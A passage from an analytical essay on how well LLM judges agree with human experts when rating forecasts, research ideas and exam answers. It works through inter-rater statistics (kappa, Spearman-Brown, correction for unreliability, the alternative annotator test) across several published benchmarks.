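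Part of the problem was that the humans had a looser standard than the judge for what counts as a match. In the pool behind the 80-pair check, the judge had accepted about 1.7% of pairs. If that rate also applied in the second study, the humans would have accepted about 18% of all pairs, more than ten times the judge's rate. The humans had only brief instructions, while the judge had a detailed rubric with examples. But a looser standard can't fully explain the disagreement, because the humans also rejected more than half of the pairs the judge accepted. They also disagreed with one another. On 30 pairs that at least two of them labelled, Fleiss' κ, a version of κ for more than two raters, was 0.135.

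Li and colleagues say that these figures do not calibrate their current scores, which come from different forecasts and a different main judge. They also no longer cite the 90% as the judge's precision. The drop from 90% to 46% is a good reason to distrust any validation in which the humans could read the judge's reasoning first, although the change of annotators and pairs may account for some of the drop.

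Even if the judge and experts agreed closely about matches, this kind of score would still have a problem, because vague forecasts are easier to match. Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini rate how general 832 of the forecasts were, without showing it any later papers. Of the most specific forecasts, 21% had a match, compared with 41% of the most general. An expert who applied the matching rule faithfully might reward vagueness as the judge does.

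### When the judge assesses the reasoning

Yang and colleagues compared the scores of Prophet Arena's LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4, with human ratings of 170 forecasts, but they don't report a correlation. The judge's scores differed from the human ones by an average of 0.42 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The average difference ranged from 0.37 for the link between the reasoning and the final probabilities to 0.44 for the treatment of uncertainty. On every criterion, more than 94% of the human ratings were within one point of the judge's. They call this "a high degree of concordance".

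A judge that gave every forecast the same score could agree closely with human ratings if those ratings varied little. Suppose that 60% of the human ratings were 4s, 30% were 3s and 10% were 5s. A judge that always answered 4 would be off by 0.40 points on average and never by more than one point, so it would beat Claude Sonnet 4 on both measures. If the human ratings were instead 10% 2s, 30% 3s, 40% 4s and 20% 5s, the same judge would be off by 0.70 points on average and within one point 90% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 would be clearly better. Yang and colleagues don't report how spread out the human ratings were, so we can't tell from their two headline figures which case is closer to the truth.

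The judge's average scores for eleven forecasting models can be used to estimate how far off a constant score would have been. The estimate assumes that the human raters saw the same differences between models and that each model supplied an equal share of the 170 forecasts. On how well the forecast weighs evidence, the models' averages range from 2.29 to 4.14, so any constant score would be off by at least 0.48 points on average, while the judge was off by 0.43. On the link to the final probabilities, a constant score would be off by at least 0.46, and the judge was off by 0.37. On the choice of sources, the averages range only from 2.97 to 3.71, and the minimum error for a constant score is 0.22, well below the judge's 0.43. So the judge probably did better than a constant score on the criteria where the models differ most, but it may not have on the choice of sources. Even this conclusion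 is somewhat generous to the judge, because it assumes that people see the same differences between models, which the check was partly meant to find out.

Nor do the published figures determine the correlation. If the judge's and the humans' scores have the same average and the same standard deviation s, then

mean squared difference = 2s²(1 − r)

where r is the Pearson correlation. Averaged over the five criteria, the absolute differences have a mean of 0.42 and a variance of 0.30, so the mean squared difference is 0.42² + 0.30, or about 0.476. The correlation then depends entirely on s.

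| Standard deviation of the scores | Implied correlation |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 |
| 1.0 | 0.76 |

All three standard deviations are plausible on a five-point scale, so the check that sounds most reassuring is consistent with a judge that ranks forecasts very well or almost at random. Yang and colleagues could resolve this by publishing the correlation, or just the distribution of the human ratings. They also don't report how much the human raters agreed with each other.

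The closest agreement is on a much narrower question about reasoning. *Beyond Naïve Prompting* (Ashok, Williams and colleagues, 2025) studies forecasts of numerical series, such as traffic or retail sales. The model also gets a written note about the circumstances, and before forecasting it has to explain how the note should change the forecast. In one task, the past values include zeros from periods of maintenance. A good explanation would be that the zeros don't reflect the normal level of the series, so the forecast should continue the underlying trend and seasonal pattern.

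The researchers wrote down the correct effect for every task. Five people recruited online checked each one, and at least four accepted it in every case. Three LLM judges (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Claude Sonnet model) decided whether a model's explanation contained the key points of the correct answer, regardless of wording.

To validate the judges, five people per item made the same comparison on a subset of the explanations, and the researchers took the majority verdict. The judges agreed with the humans on 91.7% to 93.3% of items, which would fit 55 and 56 items out of 60, with κ between 0.81 and 0.84. Raw agreement is slightly lower than the 95.0% between the two LLM judges in IdeaForecastBench, but κ is far higher. Given these figures, chance alone would have produced agreement on only 56% to 58% of items, so the judges had to separate good explanations from bad ones to agree with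 the humans this often.

This result applies only to judging whether an explanation contains certain points. Ashok and colleagues found that models, especially smaller ones, often explained the effect of the note correctly without improving their forecast much. A judge can therefore be right about the explanation even when the forecasted numbers are poor.

*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* contains a similar contrast between narrow and broad questions. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked forecasters' rationales for specific patterns on a two-point scale, and they agreed 82% of the time, with a κ of 0.56. Experienced forecasters rated the overall quality of rationales on a five-point scale, and the average κ between two of them was 0.24. This contrast is only suggestive because the raters differed as well as the questions, and two models may agree partly because they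 share habits.

### Where agreement is close and where it is not

The table lists the checks against people.

| Study | What judge and humans decided | Sample | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashok and colleagues | Whether an explanation contains the required points | A subset of explanations, five people each | 91.7% to 93.3%, κ = 0.81 to 0.84 |
| Ajith and colleagues (PreScience) | How similar a predicted abstract is to the real one | Ten candidates for each of ten papers, five people | τ-b = 0.53 or 0.57 |
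| Yang and colleagues (Prophet Arena) | How good the reasoning is on five criteria, from 1 to 5 | 170 forecasts | Mean difference 0.42, over 94% within one point |
| Wu and colleagues (CUSP) | How good a proposed solution is, from 0 to 10 | 60 answers, one person each | ρ = 0.33, mean error 0.75 |
| Li and colleagues (IdeaForecastBench) | Whether a later paper fulfils a forecast | 340 pairs, eight people | Humans confirmed 46% of the judge's matches; the judge found 4% of theirs |

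Broadly, LLM judges agree closely with people on narrow factual checks and much less on graded, open-ended quality. CUSP shows some of this pattern. Besides using a model to score answers, Wu and colleagues used another, Grok-3, to check whether each benchmark question was faithful to the scientific abstract behind it. When people reviewed questions from 200 of the scientific advances, they endorsed between 85.8% and 96.8% of those Grok-3 had kept, depending on question type. These percentages are high partly because most of the questions were sound to begin with, so they are not directly comparable with a correlation. Still, people mostly accepted Grok-3's decisions about faithfulness, but agreed only weakly with a model about how good an answer was.

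Agreement on other kinds of expert writing varies just as much, from a ρ of 0.26 for British grant applications to 0.84 for research reports in DeepResearch Arena. So agreement is not always low when judges grade quality, and agreement on one type of document is a poor predictor of agreement on another.

IdeaForecastBench doesn't fit the pattern neatly. Its judge answers a yes-or-no question and is given the later paper, yet its agreement with people is the lowest in the table. A simple answer format evidently doesn't make a question narrow. A careful reader can check in the text whether an explanation treats the maintenance zeros as uninformative, but whether a paper fulfils a forecast depends on how much resemblance is enough, and the eight annotators had no shared standard for that. PreScience also asked people to compare predictions with a real paper, but they only had to say which predictions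 came closer, and they agreed fairly well.

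## How far do experts agree with one another about forecast quality?

To interpret an LLM judge's agreement with experts, we need to know how well experts agree with one another. The studies that checked LLM judges provide little evidence on this. Much better evidence comes from a forecasting tournament that ended years before anyone used LLMs as judges.

### Ratings from the ACE tournament

The Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) tournament ran from 2011 to 2015 with funding from IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Forecasters gave probabilities for geopolitical events, such as whether six-party talks with North Korea would resume by a certain date. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, encouraged its forecasters to write rationales. In the final season, it showed some of them as "tips" to forecasters on a parallel platform, who rated the usefulness of each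 from 1 to 5. Researchers from the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities analysed the ratings in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*.

The raters knew the background because they had already made their own forecasts on the same questions. They saw each rationale without its probability, which kept them from rewarding a probability for being close to their own but also meant they couldn't check whether the reasoning supported it.

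Their rubric was CHAMPS KNOW, a checklist from the project's training for forecasters. CHAMPS stands for comparison classes, hunting for the right information, adjusting forecasts as evidence changes, mathematical and statistical models, post-mortems on errors, and selecting where effort will be useful. KNOW covers political analysis and stands for key players and their incentives, norms and protocols, other perspectives, and wildcards (improbable events that could upset the forecast). A rating of 1 meant "Not at all useful (No use of CHAMPS KNOW)", and a 5 meant "Extremely Useful (Great Integration of CHAMPS KNOW)".

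The researchers kept rationales that were written for yes-or-no questions, contained at least ten words, and had at least three ratings. This left 58,104 ratings of 5,190 rationales, or about eleven each. They then averaged agreement across the 850 pairs of raters who had rated at least 100 of the same rationales, using the original scale and two coarser versions of it.

| Scale | Average κ | Average correlation (r) |
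|---|---|---|
| Five points | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Three points (1–2, 3, 4–5) | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Two points (1–3, 4–5) | 0.12 | 0.15 |

If the ratings follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.33 means that two raters would put about 61% of pairs of rationales in the same order. This agreement is low for people with similar experience who used the same checklist on questions they all knew.

### Why a coarser scale did not help

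Agreement among the raters fell each time the researchers merged categories. This suggests that they disagreed about more than whether a rationale deserved a 3 or a 4, and that a simpler question would not have brought them closer together.

Merging the ratings removes some disagreements and magnifies others. With the cut between 3 and 4, ratings of 1 and 3 count as complete agreement, while ratings of 3 and 4, which were adjacent on the original scale, count as complete disagreement. The cut also discards information, as rounding the scores did in the six-forecast example.

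Lost information explains most of the drop in correlation from 0.33 to 0.15 when ratings are reduced to two points. On the two-point scale, the raters agreed 68.6% of the time with a κ of 0.12, which implies chance agreement of about 64%. That would happen if each rater put about 77% of rationales on one side of the cut. If two sets of normally distributed scores correlate at 0.33 and we cut both at that point, the correlation falls to about 0.19. The rest of the drop may come from raters who gave 4s more freely than others, since a fixed cut then separates different shares of each person's ratings.

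The researchers merged the ratings afterwards, so the raters never answered a yes-or-no question. Turning a vague five-point scale into a vague pass mark does not make agreement much better. Raters might agree much more on a well-defined yes-or-no question, such as whether the rationale mentions a base rate.

### Lawyers marking exam answers

Experts can agree much better than this about the quality of a long text. *LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich. Three legal experts, given brief instructions, independently marked 50 randomly drawn answers from 0 to 10. All three had a Swiss master's degree in law and had completed or were working on a doctorate. Their scores correlated at 0.70 on average. At that correlation, two graders put about 75% of pairs of answers in the same order.

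Lawyers have some advantages here over people who rate forecasts. Law students learn a standard way to answer exam questions, by identifying the issue, stating the rule and applying it to the facts. Every open question in the benchmark also has a model answer written by a professor. Nobody can write the same kind of model answer for a forecasting question, because the event is still undecided when raters read the rationale, and several lines of reasoning may be sound.

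However, the comparison probably exaggerates the difference between the two groups of experts, because the exam answers may have varied more in quality than the rationales. Average scores for the LLMs in the benchmark ranged from 10 to 70 out of 100, so if the sample included strong and weak models, the graders had some easy cases. The ACE raters saw a selection of rationales that averaged 133 words, compared with 60 in the main tournament data. The selection probably excluded many of the emptiest rationales, which made the remaining ones harder to tell apart. Fifty answers is also a small sample, although the gap between 0.33 and 0.70 is too large to be explained by chance alone.

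### Where the disagreement comes from

An agreement figure doesn't say why raters disagree, and the reason determines what to do about it.

Some raters are careless. They skim or get tired, and would score the same text differently if they read it again the next day. The ACE raters rated the tips while working on their own forecasts, and the 850 pairs come from the people who rated most, so some fatigue is likely. But carelessness would have to be very common to explain the low agreement by itself. If careful raters would have agreed at 0.70, as the lawyers did, each rater would have had to score about 31% of the rationales at random to bring the correlation down to 0.33. The best way to measure carelessness is to include some texts twice and compare the two scores each rater gives them.

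Raters also use the scale differently. One gives a 3 to anything competent while another gives it a 4. The legal grades show how large this effect can be. Fan and colleagues report a quadratic-weighted κ, which penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size, of 0.49. This version of κ is related to the correlation by

κ = 2r s₁s₂ / (s₁² + s₂² + D²)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two graders' scores and D is the difference between their averages. If both graders had the same average and the same spread, κ would equal r. The gap between 0.70 and 0.49 therefore comes entirely from how the graders used the scale. If we treat the three pairs of graders as one typical pair with equal spreads, their averages would have to differ by about 0.9 standard deviations to produce this gap. If their averages were equal, one grader's scores would have to be about two and a half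 times as spread out as the other's. So the lawyers mostly agreed on which answers were better, but they disagreed a good deal on what mark those answers deserved. Their scores differed by 1.95 points on average.

Differences in raters' averages and spreads are the easiest kind of disagreement to fix. If each rater has scored enough texts, one can subtract the rater's average from each score and divide the result by the rater's standard deviation. This would not have raised the correlation between the ACE ratings, which was only 0.33, because a correlation already ignores differences in average and spread.

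Raters can agree on every criterion and still disagree on the total, because they weight the criteria differently. In a hypothetical example, two raters give each rationale the same score for statistics (x) and the same score for political knowledge (y). Across the rationales, x and y are uncorrelated and have equal variance. One rater counts statistics three times as much as politics, and the other does the reverse. Their totals are 3x + y and x + 3y, which correlate at (3 + 3)/(9 + 1) = 0.6. With weights of four to one, the correlation is 0.47. CHAMPS KNOW has ten items and a single overall rating, so every ACE rater had to choose weights, because the scale doesn't specify any.

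Raters sometimes interpret the question differently. A "useful" rationale could be one that tells the reader something new, persuades her, or is likely to be right. The ACE scale adds to the confusion by equating usefulness with use of the checklist. A rationale such as "parliament voted the bill down this morning" may be all a reader needs, yet it uses almost none of the checklist. Two of the checklist's ten items, post-mortems and selective attention, describe a forecaster's habits over a season and rarely show up in a single paragraph.

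In a later forecasting experiment, which the researchers used to test their results on new data, raters judged how helpful the rationale was for updating their own forecasts. This question is better because it is more definite, but two honest raters should often answer it differently. Someone who missed a relevant news story learns a lot from a rationale that repeats it, while someone who already read the story learns nothing.

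There is some direct evidence that agreement depends on how the question is defined. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked rationales for 60 reasoning patterns, and their agreement varied widely. κ was above 0.60 for some patterns, such as the use of opinion polls, and below 0.20 for others. The raters, texts and three-point scale were the same throughout, so the difference must come from the patterns. Some of it may be due to how rare a pattern is, as with the matches in IdeaForecastBench, and models may not disagree for the same reasons as people. Still, a range this wide is hard to explain unless some patterns are much better defined than others.

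### Texts with more than one defensible rating

Even when the question is clear and the raters are careful, some texts can reasonably receive more than one rating. If a rationale mentions one serious risk but ignores another, a sensible expert could answer yes or no when asked whether it treats uncertainty "adequately", and might choose both if the form allowed it. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. It is hidden in most validation studies because each rater must choose one answer, and the answers are then combined into a single "gold" label for each item.

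This can lead researchers to pick the wrong judge. Suppose experts label 100 rationales as adequate or inadequate. Sixty are clear cases, and on the other 40 every expert thinks both answers are defensible. The form requires them to choose one, so out of caution they mark all 40 as inadequate. Judge A gets all 60 clear cases right but marks the other 40 as adequate. Judge B gets 15 of the clear cases wrong but marks the other 40 as inadequate, as the experts do.

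| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the gold label | 60 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| Gives an answer that the experts would defend | 100 of 100 | 85 of 100 |

The gold labels favour Judge B by a wide margin, although Judge B makes 15 real mistakes and Judge A makes none. Judge A's 40 "errors" are only a different habit for settling borderline cases. If the experts could tick every answer they found defensible, the study would pick Judge A. (Judge B might still be the better choice for someone who wants to reproduce the experts' caution, for example to screen out every doubtful forecast. But that should be a deliberate decision, not a side effect of the form.)

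Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters with nine commercial LLMs and 11 rating tasks. The judges that looked best under standard validation performed up to 31% worse than the judges chosen with ratings that allow several answers. The tasks concerned qualities such as fluency, factual consistency and toxicity, not forecasts, and the researchers had to model which additional answers the human raters would have accepted, because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. The size of the effect for forecasts is therefore unknown, but it could well be larger, since a forecast rubric relies on words like "adequate" and "well supported" at least as much as a toxicity rubric does.

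### What averaging buys

The usual remedy for disagreement is to average several experts' scores. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates how much this improves reliability.

Suppose each rating is the sum of two parts: T, which comparable raters have in common about the text, and E, which is specific to the rater on that occasion and unrelated to T and to the other raters' E. If the total variance of a rating is 1, the correlation r between two raters equals the variance of T, because they share only T, and the variance of E is 1 − r. The reliability of a single rating is therefore r itself, not r². In the ACE data, about a third of the variance in one person's ratings would be shared with another's.

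When we average k raters, T stays the same but the individual parts partly cancel, and their variance falls to (1 − r)/k. The reliability of the average is the variance of T divided by the new total:

R = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.33 and three raters, this gives 0.99/1.66, or about 0.60. With five raters it gives 1.65/2.32, or about 0.71.

| Raters averaged | r = 0.15 (ACE, two points) | r = 0.33 (ACE, five points) | r = 0.70 (law exams) |
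|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.96 |

A single lawyer's marks are about as reliable as the average of five ACE raters. The first few additional raters improve reliability the most. The table also shows that it takes eight or nine raters on a two-point scale to match three raters on a five-point scale.

These figures assume that the same raters score every text. If each text goes to a different group, as often happened in ACE, differences in strictness add noise that the correlation between two raters does not reflect. Such differences may also have added noise in CUSP. The quadratic-weighted κ does reflect this noise, so it is a better value to use in the formula. The researchers used it to compare the two models. If they also used it for the human raters, 0.24 should replace r, and the reliability is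 0.49 with three raters and 0.61 with five.

The formula also assumes that the raters' individual errors are independent. If they discuss the texts before scoring them, they will agree more, but partly because they have adopted one another's mistakes. Averaging over more raters also doesn't remove a bias they share. The ACE raters, for instance, tended to prefer long rationales, though length had almost nothing to do with accuracy.

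### When an average hides a difference of view

Averaging raters' scores works well against carelessness, because different raters' mistakes are unrelated. It also works against leniency if the same people rate everything or someone has adjusted their scores first. It works less well when raters have settled views that differ.

Suppose that half of a large group of raters care mostly about base rates and the other half care mostly about knowledge of the politicians involved. Suppose also that the ratings of two people correlate at 0.60 if they are from the same half and at 0.06 if they are from different halves. About half of all pairs are mixed, so the average correlation is 0.33, as in ACE. The Spearman-Brown formula therefore gives the same reliability as before, and a big enough panel will produce very stable averages. But those averages are a compromise that may not represent anyone's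 opinion, since they correlate at only about 0.74 with the settled view of either half.

The 850 separate correlations could show whether the ACE raters were noisy, divided into camps like this, or some of both, but the average of 0.33 can't. Each correlation is based on at least 100 rationales, so if every pair of raters had the same underlying agreement, chance would spread the correlations around 0.33 with a standard deviation of only about 0.09. If the raters were in camps, the correlations would form two clusters, one near 0.60 and one near 0.06. Researchers who have several raters per forecast should publish this distribution along with the average, since it takes no extra work.

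The same problem can appear in the ratings of a single text. Ratings of 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4 average 3.4, and so do ratings of 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1. The average is a fair summary of the first set, but the experts who gave the second may have noticed different things, and somebody should ask them what they saw before using 3.4 as the correct answer for a judge to match.

If raters disagree about how much each criterion should count, it is better to collect a score for each criterion and let readers apply their own weights. If some raters judged how persuasive a rationale was and others how likely it was to be right, adding raters won't help, because the average measures neither. The researchers have to decide which they meant to measure and collect the ratings again.

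## Is a judge as good as an expert if it agrees with experts as much as they agree with each other?

If two experts' scores for the same forecasts correlate at only 0.33, it seems unfair to expect much more of an LLM judge. Many researchers therefore compare the judge's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with one another, and conclude that the judge can stand in for an expert if its agreement is at least as high. Ajith and colleagues reasoned roughly like this about PreScience. The other examples here concern research ideas, papers and reports, which require similar judgments about quality.

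### Where judges have matched experts and where they haven't

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *InsightPro*, studied systems that generate ideas for AI research. To check their LLM judges, they had three experts score 72 ideas from six systems on six dimensions, including importance, novelty and soundness. The experts didn't know which system had produced which idea. Averaged over the dimensions, the correlation was 0.57 among the experts, 0.59 between the experts and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and 0.43 between the experts and Qwen3.8-27B, the weakest of the five judges. Astra agreed with the experts as well as they agreed with one another on every dimension except soundness, where the experts also agreed least.

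The figures are just as close for Stanford's Agentic Reviewer, an AI system that reviews research papers. Its scores correlate at 0.42 with a human reviewer's, and two human reviewers' scores correlate at 0.41. In *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026) also say that their judge's scores for the novelty of proposed solutions match experts' at rates "comparable to human-to-human baselines".

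In *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026), an LLM judge agreed with people more often than they agreed with each other. The researchers recruited 50 people online who had a graduate degree and a background in computer science or AI. Each person read two research reports written by an automated pipeline and chose the better one, and five people judged each of the ten pairs. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual participants on 68% of judgments, while two participants agreed with each other on 58%.

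The 68% should be compared with the highest score a judge could have reached, which was well below 100% because participants often disagreed. When five people split three to two, any verdict disagrees with at least two of them. Participants agreed with each other 58% of the time, so a judge that sided with the majority on every pair would have matched between 72% and 78% of individual judgments, depending on how the votes were split. GPT-5.5 sided with the majority on eight of the ten pairs. But ten pairs is a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for the 68% runs from 54% to 80%, so the judge may have been no better than a typical participant.

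The result also applies only to finished reports. Artiles and colleagues then used GPT-5.5 to compare the underlying ideas for originality and coherence, and it ranked Gemini's ideas above Claude's. Human raters, who scored a smaller set of ideas for overall quality, had ranked Claude's joint first and Gemini's last. Because the questions were different, this doesn't show that the judge was wrong, but it does show why parity on one task is weak evidence of parity on another.

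Experts clearly outperform LLM judges in the most careful of these studies. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The benchmark uses 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the proposal that the researcher preferred in 60% of pairs, and the worst did so in about 41%. Human researchers would do so in an estimated 77%. Fable 5 was only narrowly above chance, and every other model scored within two standard deviations of chance.

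The 77% for human agreement was measured differently from the models' scores. Baig and colleagues took each proposal's score from a researcher who had not discussed it with the one who supplied the label, then checked which proposal scored higher. They think this slightly underestimates human agreement. But unlike the models, the researchers had the benefit of a discussion. One reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong thought neither side had enough to work with, since the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 used few tokens and apparently couldn't search the web.

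I would put more weight on the agreement before filtering. In their initial scores, the researchers agreed with one another on only 53% of pairs. Random guessing would have matched them on 50%, so almost any model could have claimed to agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. Keeping only confident judgments made after discussion raised agreement to 68%. Requiring a gap of two points raised it to 83% for proposals that answered the same question and 79% for those that answered different ones. The researchers evidently shared some views about quality that did not show in the raw scores, and most of the models could not predict those views.

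This may also explain part of the contrast with InsightPro, where a correlation of 0.59 implies that Astra ordered about 70% of pairs as the experts did. The 72 ideas came from six systems, and Liu and colleagues did not rewrite them into a common format, so some differences may have been easy for both Astra and the experts to see. The TASTE proposals all came from one system that had already discarded its weaker attempts.

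### The ceiling set by noisy experts

If experts' scores are partly noise, even a perfect judge can't agree with them perfectly. The correction for unreliability, which Charles Spearman introduced in 1904, estimates how strong the agreement would be without the noise.

As in the Spearman-Brown formula, an expert's score is T + E, the part that comparable experts share plus the expert's own part. Write the judge's score in the same way as U + F, where U would reappear if the judge scored the forecast again and F would not. If E and F are unrelated to each other and to everything else, then the two scores vary together only because U and T do. Their covariance is therefore the covariance of U and T. To turn a covariance into a correlation, we divide by the standard deviations of the two scores, and the noise has made both of these larger. Reliability is the variance of T divided by the variance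 of T + E, so the standard deviation of T is √reliability times that of the full score. This gives

observed correlation = true correlation × √(judge's reliability × experts' reliability)

where the true correlation is the one between U and T.

The ACE raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.33. A noiseless judge that matched their shared view exactly, with a true correlation of 1 and a reliability of 1, would correlate with a single rater at only √0.33, or 0.57. The average of five raters has a reliability of 0.71, so the same judge's correlation with that average could reach √0.71, or 0.84.

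We correct an observed correlation for noise in the experts' scores by dividing it by the ceiling. For a reported correlation of 0.45, the corrected value depends heavily on what the researchers compared the judge with.

| Experts correlate at | Judge compared with | Ceiling | 0.45 after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 (ACE) | One expert | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| 0.33 (ACE) | Mean of three | 0.77 | 0.58 |
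| 0.33 (ACE) | Mean of five | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| 0.70 (law exams) | One expert | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| 0.70 (law exams) | Mean of five | 0.96 | 0.47 |

A correlation of 0.45 with a single ACE rater would be a strong result, since it implies a correlation of 0.78 with the raters' shared view, but 0.45 with the mean of five raters' scores would be modest.

The table does not correct for the judge's own noise. Dividing by the square root of the judge's reliability as well would show how good the judge might be if its scores were averaged over many runs. That correction is inappropriate for someone who plans to run the judge once, because the scores they use will contain the noise.

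The formula also helps interpret CUSP's correlation of 0.33 between the judge and single evaluators. Nobody measured how well those evaluators agreed with one another. If they correlated at 0.33, like the ACE raters, the judge was exactly as good as one of them. If they correlated at 0.70, like the lawyers, the judge's corrected correlation was 0.39, while a single evaluator's would have been 0.84.

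The same algebra partly supports the parity argument. If experts correlate with each other at r and the judge correlates with a single expert at a, then an expert correlates with the experts' shared view at √r, and the judge correlates with it at a/√r. These two correlations are equal when a = r. So if the assumptions hold, a judge that agrees with individual experts as much as they agree with each other tracks their shared view as well as one expert does.

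How useful it is to match one expert depends on r. When r is 0.33, a judge as good as one expert correlates at 0.57 with what experts have in common, and most of the variation in its scores comes from something else. Averaging the scores of five experts raises the correlation to 0.84, but averaging runs of the judge may not help. If the judge gives nearly the same scores on every run, as it tends to at temperature 0, it will repeat its mistakes, and the average of five runs will still correlate at about 0.57.

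### The fair human benchmark

Researchers sometimes compare the judge with a panel's average score but compare each expert with other individual experts. This favours the judge, because an average is less noisy than one person's score and so is easier to agree with.

*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) gave four LLMs 30 business scenarios and had an LLM judge score the resulting decisions on criteria such as how well each was justified and whether it respected the scenario's constraints. The judge's agreement with the panel of 16 experts was 0.715, more than four times the experts' agreement with one another (0.158), so by this measure the judge looks much better than an expert.

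The fair comparison is between the judge and one expert, each measured against a panel average. We can estimate the expert's figure from r. One expert correlates with the shared view at √r, and the average of k others correlates with it at √R, where R is the reliability of that average. If their errors are independent, then

expected correlation of one expert with the mean of k others = √(r × R)

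With r = 0.158 and k = 15, the Spearman-Brown formula gives R = 0.74, so the benchmark is √(0.158 × 0.74), or about 0.34. The judge still scores roughly twice the benchmark, but more than half of its apparent lead came from how the comparison was made.

This calculation assumes that 0.158 is an ordinary correlation. Some measures of agreement within a panel also penalize differences in how strictly raters score, so they can be far lower than the correlation, as they were for the lawyers. If the 16 experts' scores correlated at 0.33, the benchmark would be 0.54.

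With other numbers, the fair benchmark can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a judge correlates at 0.45 with the mean of five ACE raters. We would expect a sixth rater to correlate with that mean at √(0.33 × 0.71), or 0.48, so the judge is slightly worse than a rater, even though 0.45 is higher than the 0.33 correlation between two raters.

This matters for InsightPro too. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.59 between Astra and "the human scores", which could mean each expert's scores or the average of the three experts' scores. If it means each expert's scores, Astra is level with the experts, because its 0.02 lead over them is negligible with 72 ideas. If it means the average, the benchmark is about 0.67 and Astra falls short of it.

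Researchers who have the raw scores don't need the formula. They can correlate each expert's scores with the average of the other experts' scores and report the mean of these correlations. Including the expert's own scores in the average would inflate the result, because those scores would partly correlate with themselves. With 16 experts whose scores correlate at 0.158, the expected figure would rise from 0.34 to 0.46.

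### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) turned this kind of comparison into a statistical test in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It asks whether the judge represents a group of experts at least about as well as one of its members does. It works as follows:

1. At least three experts and the judge score the same sample of forecasts.
2. The researchers set one expert aside. For each forecast, they measure how far this expert's score is from the scores of the remaining experts, and how far the judge's score is from those same scores.
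3. Whichever of the two is closer wins the forecast. If they are equally close, both win it.
4. The researchers calculate the share of forecasts that the judge wins and the share that the expert wins. They test whether the judge's share is higher than the expert's share minus an allowance, ε.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 with each expert set aside in turn, and adjust for the number of tests. The judge passes overall if it passes against at least half of the experts.

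The tram forecast from earlier illustrates steps 2 and 3. The judge gave it a 4, and the two transport experts gave it a 3 and a 2. Suppose a third expert gives it a 4. For numerical scores, the distance is the square root of the average squared difference.

| Expert set aside | Remaining experts' scores | Expert's distance | Judge's distance | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a 3 | 2 and 4 | 1.00 | 1.41 | Expert |
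| Gave a 2 | 3 and 4 | 1.58 | 0.71 | Judge |
| Gave a 4 | 3 and 2 | 1.58 | 1.58 | Both |

The allowance, ε, is there because a judge costs less than an expert. Calderon and colleagues suggest setting it at 0.2 when the annotators are experts and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. With an ε of 0.2, a judge that wins 45% of forecasts can pass against an expert who wins 60%, if the sample is large enough. Passing therefore means that the judge is good enough given its lower cost, not that it is as good as an expert.

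The test compares two figures of the same kind, which is an advantage over setting 0.715 beside 0.158. But when it uses distances between scores and the experts agree as little as the ACE raters, it has a serious weakness, because a judge can pass by giving every forecast the experts' average score. If the experts' scores have variance σ², that judge's average squared distance from any expert is σ². The average squared distance between two equally strict experts is 2σ²(1 − r), where r is the correlation between their scores. This is larger than σ² whenever r is below 0.5, so the judge is then closer to the experts than they are to each other.

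A judge that can't tell forecasts apart could therefore represent the experts better than they represent one another. With three experts, bell-shaped scores and r = 0.33, it would win on about 57% of forecasts and the expert on 43%, even before the allowance. With a sample of a hundred, it would pass easily. This is a practical concern because real judges' scores do bunch together, as Gemma's did on the grant applications. One solution is to run the test on pairs of forecasts, reducing everyone's scores to which of the two is better. A judge that always gives the same score would then have no preferences to compare with the experts'. At the very least, a study that reports a pass should also report a rank correlation.

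### When judges and experts make the same mistakes

The calculations so far assume that the judge's errors are unrelated to the experts' errors. If the judge and the experts both rate a text higher because of the same irrelevant feature, that shared error counts as agreement.

An invented example shows how badly this comparison can mislead. Suppose the experts want to measure how well reasoned a forecast is, but detail also impresses them, and in this sample detail is uncorrelated with the quality of reasoning. Reasoning accounts for 10% of the variance in each expert's scores, detail for 23%, and individual noise for 67%. Two experts' scores therefore correlate at 0.33, as in ACE. One noiseless judge measures only the quality of reasoning, and another measures only detail.

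| | Correlation with one expert | Correlation with quality of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning judge | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Detail judge | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Another expert | 0.33 | 0.32 |

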